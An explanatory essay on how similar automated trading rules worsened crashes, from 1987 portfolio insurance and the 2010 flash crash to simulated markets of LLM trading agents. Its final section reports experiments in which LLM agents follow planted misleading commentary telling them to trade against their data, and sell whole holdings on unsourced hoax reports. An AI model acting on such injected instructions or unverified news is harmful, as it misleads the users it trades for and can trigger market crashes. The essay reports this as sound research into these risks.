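The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after disappointing trade figures and a proposal to end tax breaks for takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%, but portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion or more that their models required. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

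On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, $2.8 billion of it by just three of them. This was more than 40% of futures volume, excluding market makers' own trading. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, out of a total of about $21 billion. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the more expensive shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The task force calculated that even these sales were a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required.

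Tuesday's trading offers a rough test of the insurers' influence. When the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading at 12:15 p.m., most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After the exchange reopened, they resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt also removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers of shares, so the pause in the insurers' selling may not explain the whole rise.

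### How much of the crash did the rule cause?

The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes the "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. According to this theory, futures sales and arbitrage turned a moderate decline into a crash. Unlike an information cascade, this kind of cascade doesn't require anyone to learn from other people's decisions. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, rejected the theory soon after the crash. It argued that the theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from a general fall in the market rather than causing it (CFTC, 1988).

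Several economists thought the insurers' sales were too small to explain the crash. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) quotes Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, who put the sales that Monday at 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. Leland and Rubinstein asked how selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. By another calculation from the time, the sales should have lowered prices by about a hundredth as much as they fell. Some economists therefore looked for news bad enough to justify the new prices, but found little. Share prices also fell abroad. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although part of that fall was delayed from Friday, when a storm had closed the London market.

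Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that the sceptics were wrong to rely on the usual assumption that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers their price by about 1%. In their theory, the effect of a sale depends on how fast the market trades, and one day in index futures corresponds to about 225 days in an individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in the futures market is therefore like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for about 225 days. They calculate that the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by about 17%. The conventional method predicts a fall of 0.63%, and the actual fall was 32%.

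That would make portfolio insurance responsible for roughly half of the crash, but the figure is uncertain. Kyle (who had worked for the Brady task force) and Obizhaeva estimated their formula from orders in US shares between 2001 and 2005. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25%, and only 0.6% for the flash crash of 2010, when they fell 5%. Portfolio insurance very probably made the fall in 1987 worse, and the concentration of sales among a few firms supports this, but nobody has measured precisely how much of the fall it caused.

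### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that used mathematical models to pick shares suffered some of the worst losses in their history, even though the stock market rose on the first three days. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be almost impossible, so the firm's risk estimates had left something out.

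Hedge funds do not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used a simple strategy of their own to reconstruct what might have happened. Every day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. It puts equal amounts into both, so a general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out. The strategy makes money when yesterday's losers recover and yesterday's winners fall back.

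The average daily return on this strategy, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money pursued such opportunities. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo estimated that by 2006 a fund needed about $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short per dollar of capital to earn what it had earned in 1998 with $1 of each. The table shows how the strategy would have done at both levels of borrowing:

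| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy, $1 bought and $1 sold short | Strategy, $4 bought and $4 sold short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday evening, the fund that had borrowed more had lost over a quarter of its capital in three days. If it kept its positions, its daily returns for the week added up to a loss of only 1.7% (5.5% with compounding). Many funds had already cut their positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits, and so missed part of the recovery.

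Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund or bank trading desk sold a portfolio of this type quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares that they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused the further losses on Thursday. Friday's rebound supports this account, because a lasting change in the shares' value would not have reversed. The initial seller was probably not an ordinary share fund, because the S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused a crisis in bond markets, the same strategy had shown little sign of distress. Khandani and Lo suggest that this was because fewer firms then combined bond and share strategies, less money followed these share strategies, and funds borrowed less.

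They call their hypotheses tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. In a sequel with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to revise the timing, placing the main sell-off between the market's opening and 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August, after a smaller one on 1 August. They also concluded that some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew, starting on Wednesday 8 August. The first seller's identity and the size of its portfolio remain unknown.

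### Rules that make institutions alike

The funds' strategies probably overlapped because their managers had searched the same historical data for patterns. Khandani and Lo add that many managers built their portfolios with the same commercial risk models, from suppliers such as MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT. A manager who uses such a model to avoid one type of risk may be left with the same other risks as everyone else who uses it. This explanation is an inference, because Khandani and Lo could not compare the funds' portfolios.

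Risk models can also make institutions sell together even when their holdings differ in detail. Banks often limit their positions by value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred, for example. If a bank caps this loss at £2.33 million and prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold about £100 million of shares. If typical movements double to 2%, it can hold only £50 million, even if it has lost nothing. Selling the excess reduces one bank's risk, but twenty such banks would sell £1 billion between them, which could move prices further and require more sales.

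The economists Avinash Persaud, Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin raised this objection in the early 2000s, when regulators were encouraging banks to manage risk with such models. The calculation assumes that the bank's actions don't affect prices, which is nearly true for one bank but false when a whole industry follows similar rules. Buying a risk model from a different supplier wouldn't help much if that model also led the bank to sell when volatility rose.

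Even spreading risk, the standard advice to investors, can make institutions fail together. Imagine two banks, one that lends only to farms and one that lends only to shops. In any year, each sector has a 90% chance of no losses, an 8% chance of losing a fifth of its loans' value and a 2% chance of losing two fifths. A bank fails if it loses more than 15%. Now suppose each bank lends half its money to each sector. Both banks survive if only one sector loses a fifth, but both fail if both sectors lose a fifth or if either loses two fifths.

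| Chance in a year | Each bank lends to one sector | Both banks lend to both sectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

In this example, the second arrangement makes each bank less than half as likely to fail, but makes a joint failure over four times as likely. It is worse for society if a joint failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. That is possible because when only one bank fails, the other can take over its customers and loans. Wolf Wagner analysed this trade-off in 2010. Nicholas Beale and colleagues found in 2011 that when joint failures are costly enough, banks should still spread their risks, but each in a different way.

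### When similar trading does no harm

Studies of automated trading have found cases where similar trading helped. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) studied trading between euros, dollars and yen from September 2003 to December 2007. Their data showed whether a human or a computer was on each side of a trade. If computers made half of all purchases and half of all sales, and buyers and sellers were matched at random, a quarter of trades would have a computer on both sides. Computers that are all buying at the same moment cannot trade with each other, so a share lower than random matching would produce suggests that their strategies are alike.

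Chaboud and colleagues found that the computers' strategies seemed to be highly correlated, but this did not make the market work worse on average. According to a summary on the blog Daily Speculations, an earlier draft of their paper found no evident causal link between algorithmic trading and higher volatility. Some prices also became more consistent with each other. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 115 yen, a euro should cost 161 yen. When it costs 162, a trader can profit by buying euros with dollars, selling them for yen and changing the yen back into dollars. Such opportunities became rarer as computers traded more, mainly because computers accepted the prices on offer.

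Benos, Brugler and colleagues, in *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, studied firms in the UK share market whose programs react in thousandths or millionths of a second and hold positions briefly. These firms traded more alike than a comparison group of investment banks did. But when they bought or sold together, the effect on prices tended to last, which suggests that they were responding to the same genuine information. Prices usually recover after sales that only reflect a need for cash, as they did on 10 August 2007. The evidence comes from favourable conditions, since the study covers the 20 largest companies in the FTSE 100 over four months of 2012 (Billio 2015, in a discussion also titled *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*). An average over such a period reveals little about a day when many firms are forced to sell.

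Borrowing explains part of the difference between these cases and August 2007. With $1 of shares bought and $1 sold short, the strategy that Khandani and Lo reconstructed lost 6.9% in three days, which a fund could probably have waited out. With four times as much of each, it lost 27%. High-frequency traders also have less to sell in a crisis because they hold positions only briefly. Liquidity matters too, but it can shrink when traders need it most. Funds that use such strategies normally help sellers by buying shares that have just fallen, so when these funds ran short of capital, the market lost some of its usual buyers.

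The 1987 crash shows that a selling rule can be dangerous even without borrowing. A portfolio insurer that sold 20% of its shares after a 10% fall reacted as strongly as a fund that had borrowed up to a limit of three times its capital. Computers that sell an overpriced currency stop once the price is right, so their similarity speeds up the correction. But selling by portfolio insurers pushed the price down further, and their models required more selling as the price fell.

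## Does faster trading make market failures worse?

Flash crashes are the main reason to think that speed makes market errors more dangerous, although speed was never the only thing that went wrong in them. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, on top of earlier losses, then recovered most of that fall within half an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery. By contrast, portfolio insurers had a weekend to plan their sales before the crash of October 1987, and hedge fund managers had several days in August 2007 to decide whether to cut their positions.

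### The crash of 6 May 2010

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth about $55,000. In the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the futures regulator and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, traced the following sequence:

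| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | A gradual decline becomes steep |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
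| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

The fund group, Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect the value of shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a rule normally stops a large order from swamping the market, but it relies on trading volume as a sign of demand. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas the regulators found that the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

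In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold all day while holding little. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and some 190 slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Yet during the fall, investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other investors wanted to buy. Arbitrageurs absorbed most of the difference by buying futures and selling shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

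Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had just bought, and the price fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between these traders' activity and price changes was the same during the fall as on the three previous days, whereas the slower market makers' behaviour changed. The fast traders bought, held briefly and sold as usual, but their usual capacity was far too small to absorb the selling.

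In the last stage, the E-mini lost 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, according to a document that the SEC published. Nearly half of that loss came in five thousandths of a second, when stop orders for about 400 contracts took effect. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds to prevent more stop orders from triggering each other. During the pause, traders could still enter and cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed.

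The pause covered only the futures market. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

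### Competing explanations

The regulators blamed the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts in a market that was already nervous and short of buyers. Several market participants told Euromoney that they did not believe this (*Hot potato may be a red herring*). The sale was less than 2% of the day's E-mini volume, and Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts a far smaller fall than the one that occurred. But a sale can do more damage if the usual buyers have already left. Aldrich and colleagues, who had records of the whole order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell) to the thousandth of a second, found the regulators' account consistent with the data.

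In 2015 US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs ran for over four hours on the day of the 2010 flash crash and changed its sell orders more than 81,000 times. At one point those orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance. He received a year of home detention after helping the government to catch others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

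Sarao's guilty plea does not settle how much of the crash he caused. The court found that he cancelled the orders at 2:40 New York time, five minutes before the low. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders so far from the current price had little or no connection with later price changes. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some program was monitoring those orders and left the market because of them.

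*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports that Nanex, a market-data company, blamed the crash on floods of orders and slow data. Aldrich and colleagues found a delay that fits this explanation. Reports of some trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began to arrive late when the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled them as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. The recovery also came just after the five-second pause, which usually gets the credit, so the relabelling may have contributed too. CME Group (2010) cited the pause when it urged regulators to require similar mechanisms in other markets. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary, because heavy trading may have caused both the delay and the fall in prices.

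Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen point to a break in the links between markets. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that arbitrage between trading venues stopped just before the crash, and that the shares where it stopped earliest crashed first. The fund then had to find buyers in the futures market alone. At one point the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than SPY, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling there. They call their evidence suggestive in their own paper, also called *The Flash Crash*.

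The fast traders all kept their holdings small, and many investors had placed stop orders that triggered at similar prices. These simple similarities mattered, but none of the explanations above requires many traders to have used the same model.

### Treasuries, sterling and cryptocurrency

Later episodes combined speed, likeness and a shortage of buyers in different proportions.

| Event | Size | Duration | Trigger | What seems to have mattered most |
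| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | 5–6% | Under 5 minutes down, up to 25 back | One large automated sale (disputed) | Too few buyers for the pace of selling |
| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points | 12 minutes in all | None found | Thin liquidity |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | About 9% against the dollar | Minutes | Hedging and stop-loss sales at a quiet hour | Thin liquidity |
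| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Over $19 billion of positions closed | Minutes to hours | News of US tariffs | Borrowing and similar closing rules |

On the morning of October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, found no single cause for the swing. Standing orders had shrunk sharply in the hour before the swing. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time some offered almost nothing for sale. Fast trading firms kept that gap narrow but cut the quantities they offered, which accounted for most of the reduction in standing orders.

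Many funds had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates, and their closing of this crowded trade helped push yields down over the preceding weeks. But holdings changed little during the 12 minutes, so the crowded trade explains the general decline better than it explains the sudden fall and rebound in yields. Trading never stopped that morning, yet prices came back. This is another reason not to assume that the pause in 2010 caused the recovery that followed.

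On 7 October 2016, sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016*, by the Bank for International Settlements' Markets Committee, puts the fall at about 9%, much of which soon reversed. One part of the fall lasted around eight seconds, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*. Some traders were selling to hedge options, and the fall set off stop-loss orders. In the speech *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), a Bank of England director, noted that both human and automated traders withdrew. According to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*, a Bank of England staff paper found that most trades were small but very numerous, and that the later price drops were abnormal. The same selling at midday would probably have moved the price much less, however fast the programs were.

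The US government's announcement of new tariffs on Chinese goods triggered the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, and Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record price, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Crypto exchanges close a trader's position automatically when losses have used up most of the collateral. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), the exchange does so once the price has fallen by 9%. If the price drops much further before the exchange can sell, the collateral no longer covers the loss and an insurance fund pays the rest.

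When the insurance funds ran out that day, several exchanges resorted to autodeleveraging, forcibly closing the positions of traders who were in profit. On one of them, Hyperliquid, these closures totalled about $2.05 billion, and a large number of accounts lost some or all of their positions within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader who held a profitable position to offset a loss elsewhere could suddenly lose that protection. Similarity played a larger role here than in the other three events, because the exchanges' software carried out a fire sale by applying much the same rule to many people who had borrowed against the same few assets.

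It is unclear how much of the fall came from forced selling rather than the news. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compared seven such episodes, looking for a warning sign in which prices take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. The sign was absent in October 2025, as expected if the shock came from outside. But it was present before the April 2025 fall, which also followed tariff news, so it does not reliably distinguish between the two causes. Researchers also have to infer individual forced sales from their effects, because Binance, a large exchange, has stopped publishing records of them (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026).

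The programs in all four events followed rules people had fixed in advance, such as selling 9% of recent volume or closing a position at a set loss. As of early December 2026, no published investigation appears to have shown that AI agents caused or worsened a flash crash, although traders often suspect some kind of automation.

### Price spikes too fast for people

Smaller crashes and spikes may happen many times a day. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. The statistical pattern of the events changed at durations of roughly a second or less, about the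 time a chess grandmaster needs to notice a threat to the king. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines interact.

An event can meet the definition without machines reacting to one another. Suppose someone sends a single order to sell 5,000 shares when buyers want only 400 at each price. The order meets all the demand at 12 prices and some at a thirteenth within a thousandth of a second. This counts as a run of 12 falls, although only one trader, possibly a person, made a decision. Tobias Braun and colleagues (2018) found that in at least 60% of the events they studied, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change.

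*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* attributes mini flash crashes to market regulation. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. They also let traders send orders that an exchange fills at once, at worse and worse prices if necessary, without checking for better prices elsewhere. If that is right, changing the rules would make these crashes rarer even if trading stayed just as fast, though any crash that did happen would still end before anyone could step in.

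### What fast traders contribute

On ordinary days, automated traders make markets cheaper to use. The best-known evidence comes from Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having clerks enter them, which gave trading programs fresher information. The exchange made the change for some shares before others, so the researchers could compare shares with and without it at the same time. Automated trading increased, and for large companies the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, narrowed. Quoted prices also reflected new information sooner, before trades revealed it. There was no clear effect for small companies.

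That study covers a fairly calm period of mostly rising prices, and Hendershott and colleagues said the benefits might not extend to turbulent markets. The study also measures automated trading in general, including programs that spread pension funds' orders over several hours.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) took the most extreme ten-second price moves in 40 large US shares in 2008 and 2009, about one interval in a thousand, and checked whether high-frequency traders had bought or sold. On average they did the opposite of other traders, which dampened the moves. There was little evidence that they caused them. But when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

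A likely reason is that these firms rely on spreading their risk. A firm might hold 100 positions, each of which typically gains or loses £10,000 in a bad minute. If the shares move independently, most gains and losses cancel, and the total is typically about £100,000. If the shares' movements correlate at 0.5, the total is about £710,000, by the same arithmetic as for correlated errors. A firm that can afford to lose £300,000 can therefore buy when single shares fall, but has to sell when they all fall together.

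This exception matters for shared judgement because if many investors rely on similar AI systems that make the same mistake, they will probably sell many shares at once, which is when fast traders stop helping. Evidence that fast traders steady single shares therefore gives little reassurance about a shared error. The official report on the 2014 Treasury episode raised a similar concern, that better liquidity on average might come with rare but severe disruptions.

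### Why firms buy more speed than investors need

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) argue that firms would keep paying for speed even if it did nothing for investors. The E-mini and SPY follow the same index. When the E-mini rises in Chicago, offers to sell SPY in New York are briefly too cheap, and the first program to accept them makes a profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical length of such an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the profit from each one barely changed, so competing firms needed more speed to win about the same amount.

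Suppose five equally fast firms share a prize of £10 million a year, or £2 million each. A faster connection costs £1.5 million. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes £8.5 million, while the other four get nothing. So all five buy it, split the prize equally again and are left with £0.5 million each. Investors get correct prices a few thousandths of a second sooner, which is of almost no use to someone saving for retirement.

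Investors also pay for the race through wider spreads. When news arrives, a dealer tries to cancel its outdated offer while other firms try to accept it. If the dealer is one of ten equally fast firms, its message reaches the exchange first only one time in ten. The dealer loses money when another firm accepts the outdated offer first, and has to charge all customers more to cover these losses. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of such races in the E-mini. High-frequency traders normally made 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a standing offer, but their share was 58% just before the price rose and 15% just after.

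Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) measured the race using records of every message to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. A typical FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute, and the winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but the researchers estimate that ending them would reduce investors' trading costs by about 17%, and that the races are worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

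Competition to trade fastest also rewards firms for acting alike, since they all respond to the same signal in the same direction. It penalises any firm that stops to check whether the signal is true. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged. A program that waited ten seconds for a second source would have been right that day, but on most days, when the news is true, it would lose to programs that don't wait.

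### Separating speed from everything else

Speed has rarely changed on its own, so its effect is hard to isolate. The cleanest test uses heavy rain, which disrupts the microwave links that the fastest firms use to send prices between Chicago and New York. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov (2020) found that when rain removed these firms' advantage, trading became cheaper for others. This is good evidence that differences in speed between traders raise trading costs for others on ordinary days. It does not show what happens in a crash, or what would happen if everyone became slower by the same amount.

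The mutual fund's own history is the closest thing to a test for crashes, because it had once sold 75,000 contracts over five hours and on 6 May sold the same number in 20 minutes. The market makers and high-frequency traders that Kirilenko and colleagues studied never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. If nobody else had bought, they would have reached that limit after 24 minutes at the slower pace of 250 contracts a minute, and in under two minutes at the pace of 6 May. An investor who thinks that shares look cheap can decide whether to buy in 24 minutes, but hardly in two. Conditions on the two days differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the crash a slower sale would have prevented.

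Simulations can vary one factor at a time, but their results depend on their assumptions. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), price falls of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes occurred only when fast traders were present. The model's fast traders also use different strategies from the slow ones and tend to sell at the same moment, so the result does not separate the effect of speed from the effect of acting alike. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* that real Bitcoin data cannot separate the effects of order flow, borrowing and outside news, because all three change together. In their simulated market, moderately reducing a measure intended to represent borrowing lowered the predicted share of runs that crashed from 17.6% to 13.6%, while a similar reduction in one-sided trading made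 little difference.

Faster crashes have also been shorter. The Dow's fall in October 1987 did not reverse that day, whereas in May 2010 the market recovered most of its losses before it closed. People who kept their shares through the 2010 crash lost little, and the losses fell on those whose shares were sold automatically near the bottom.

In 2010 the fund's program checked the market only once a minute, but it still sold faster than investors could decide to buy. That speed probably mattered more than the millionths of a second that high-frequency firms compete over. An LLM that needs several seconds to reach a decision is far too slow to win a race against those firms in London, but it could easily place orders at the program's pace.

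## What happens in simulated markets where AI agents decide?

Few financial firms let an LLM place orders on its own. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that acted within preset rules, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. At most 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades within the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Research systems are also limited. Guo's *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) finds that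 most look for trading signals and few handle the whole process through to execution and risk control.

Small investors have adopted AI agents faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. This count doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how often their trades coincide. In November the Bank of England still considered agent use limited in functions that matter to the whole financial system, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

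Nobody has yet been able to watch a large population of LLM agents trade through a crisis, so researchers simulate one. They can fix an asset's true value and replay the same day with more agents, different models or new rules. But they also have to choose who else trades and how far each sale moves the price. The Bank of England is running its own simulations under the name Project Logos.

### Accurate prices until the news is wrong

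In a classic laboratory experiment, people trade an asset whose value they can work out. For instance, if cash earns 5% a round, a share that pays 70p a round on average is worth £14. Human traders often bid the price far above the asset's value before it collapses. Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with LLMs, sometimes using copies of one model and sometimes several different models. The LLMs mostly traded near the calculated value and produced only small bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

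This fits Hansen and Lee's finding that AI traders seldom copy the crowd, but an asset whose value anyone can calculate favours a system trained on textbooks. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which LLM traders did form bubbles on a simulated social network.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross, Eric So and colleagues tested whether more capable models trade more alike. They gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Any competent trader buys when an asset is clearly cheap, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. If a model usually buys one share for every dollar of underpricing, but buys 25 when the gap is $20, the remainder is five shares. They then correlated these remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

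The remainders correlated more strongly in pairs of models that scored higher on two general ability tests, neither of which measures trading skill. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010 however many such models traded, compared with 0.021 for one model. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging over even a very large number of these models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

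The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model can shift six results at once. The finding about companies rests on only three same-company pairs, because the models came from four companies with at most two each, and a test on three pairs could detect only a very large effect. Weaker models may also answer more erratically. If two models have identical habits but half the variation in each one's remainders is random, their correlation cannot exceed 0.5. The rise in correlation with capability may therefore partly reflect steadier answers rather than more similar reasoning. That would make little difference to a market, though, because random differences cancel out, leaving the effect of the steady habits.

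Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in a single asset whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of one LLM, mixed with "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. The more LLM agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only LLMs traded, the price typically settled within $1.33 of the true value with a small Gemini model, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but did worst, because it placed smaller orders when it saw a mispricing. The task required little judgement, since every agent received a slightly noisy estimate of the true value.

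The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same misleading commentary. In every round, eight comments said the estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When only LLMs traded, price errors were five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. Sonnet traded in the right direction 42% of the time, Haiku 54% and Gemini 68%, compared with 100% for all three with neutral commentary.

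An agent that fully believed the comments would value a $120 asset at about $92 to $96 and sell at any higher price, so believing them almost guarantees large errors. The experiment therefore mainly measures how readily these models accept an instruction that contradicts their data, and eight unanimous comments are an extreme test. Each setting had only three runs, with models that are now well behind the best. Each market also contained only one LLM, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of LLMs would have done better.

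### How many agents does a crash need?

Real news rarely comes with trading instructions, and neither did the news in Wang and Saxena's test of three newer LLMs. Each model held 300 shares in a company and saw recent prices and one unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash sold every time, and gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases. Nearly every sale was of the whole holding. Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large price fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought.

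DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases when shown the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House or a similar one about the Pentagon. Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and its stated reason was nearly always that the report needed confirmation. Gemini did much better when the 2013 message named Barack Obama instead of "the President", apparently because it recognised the hoax. Tests on famous events can therefore overstate how careful a model is.

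Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares, decided once every four minutes and followed the behaviour the researchers had measured. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. After the false report about the company's accounts, the price crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more.

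The pace of selling explains much of this. In the same market without agents, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by only 2.6%. The other traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 too low. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares between them, but the fourteen in fifteen that receive the report sell theirs within about four minutes, or some 470 shares a second. The price has to drop by nearly $6 before other traders buy that many. The average fall was 9.6%, and the part not explained by pace probably comes from the uneven arrival of orders and from the assumption that each sale moves the price further when the market is volatile. Without that assumption, 200 agents never caused a crash, although 400 always did.

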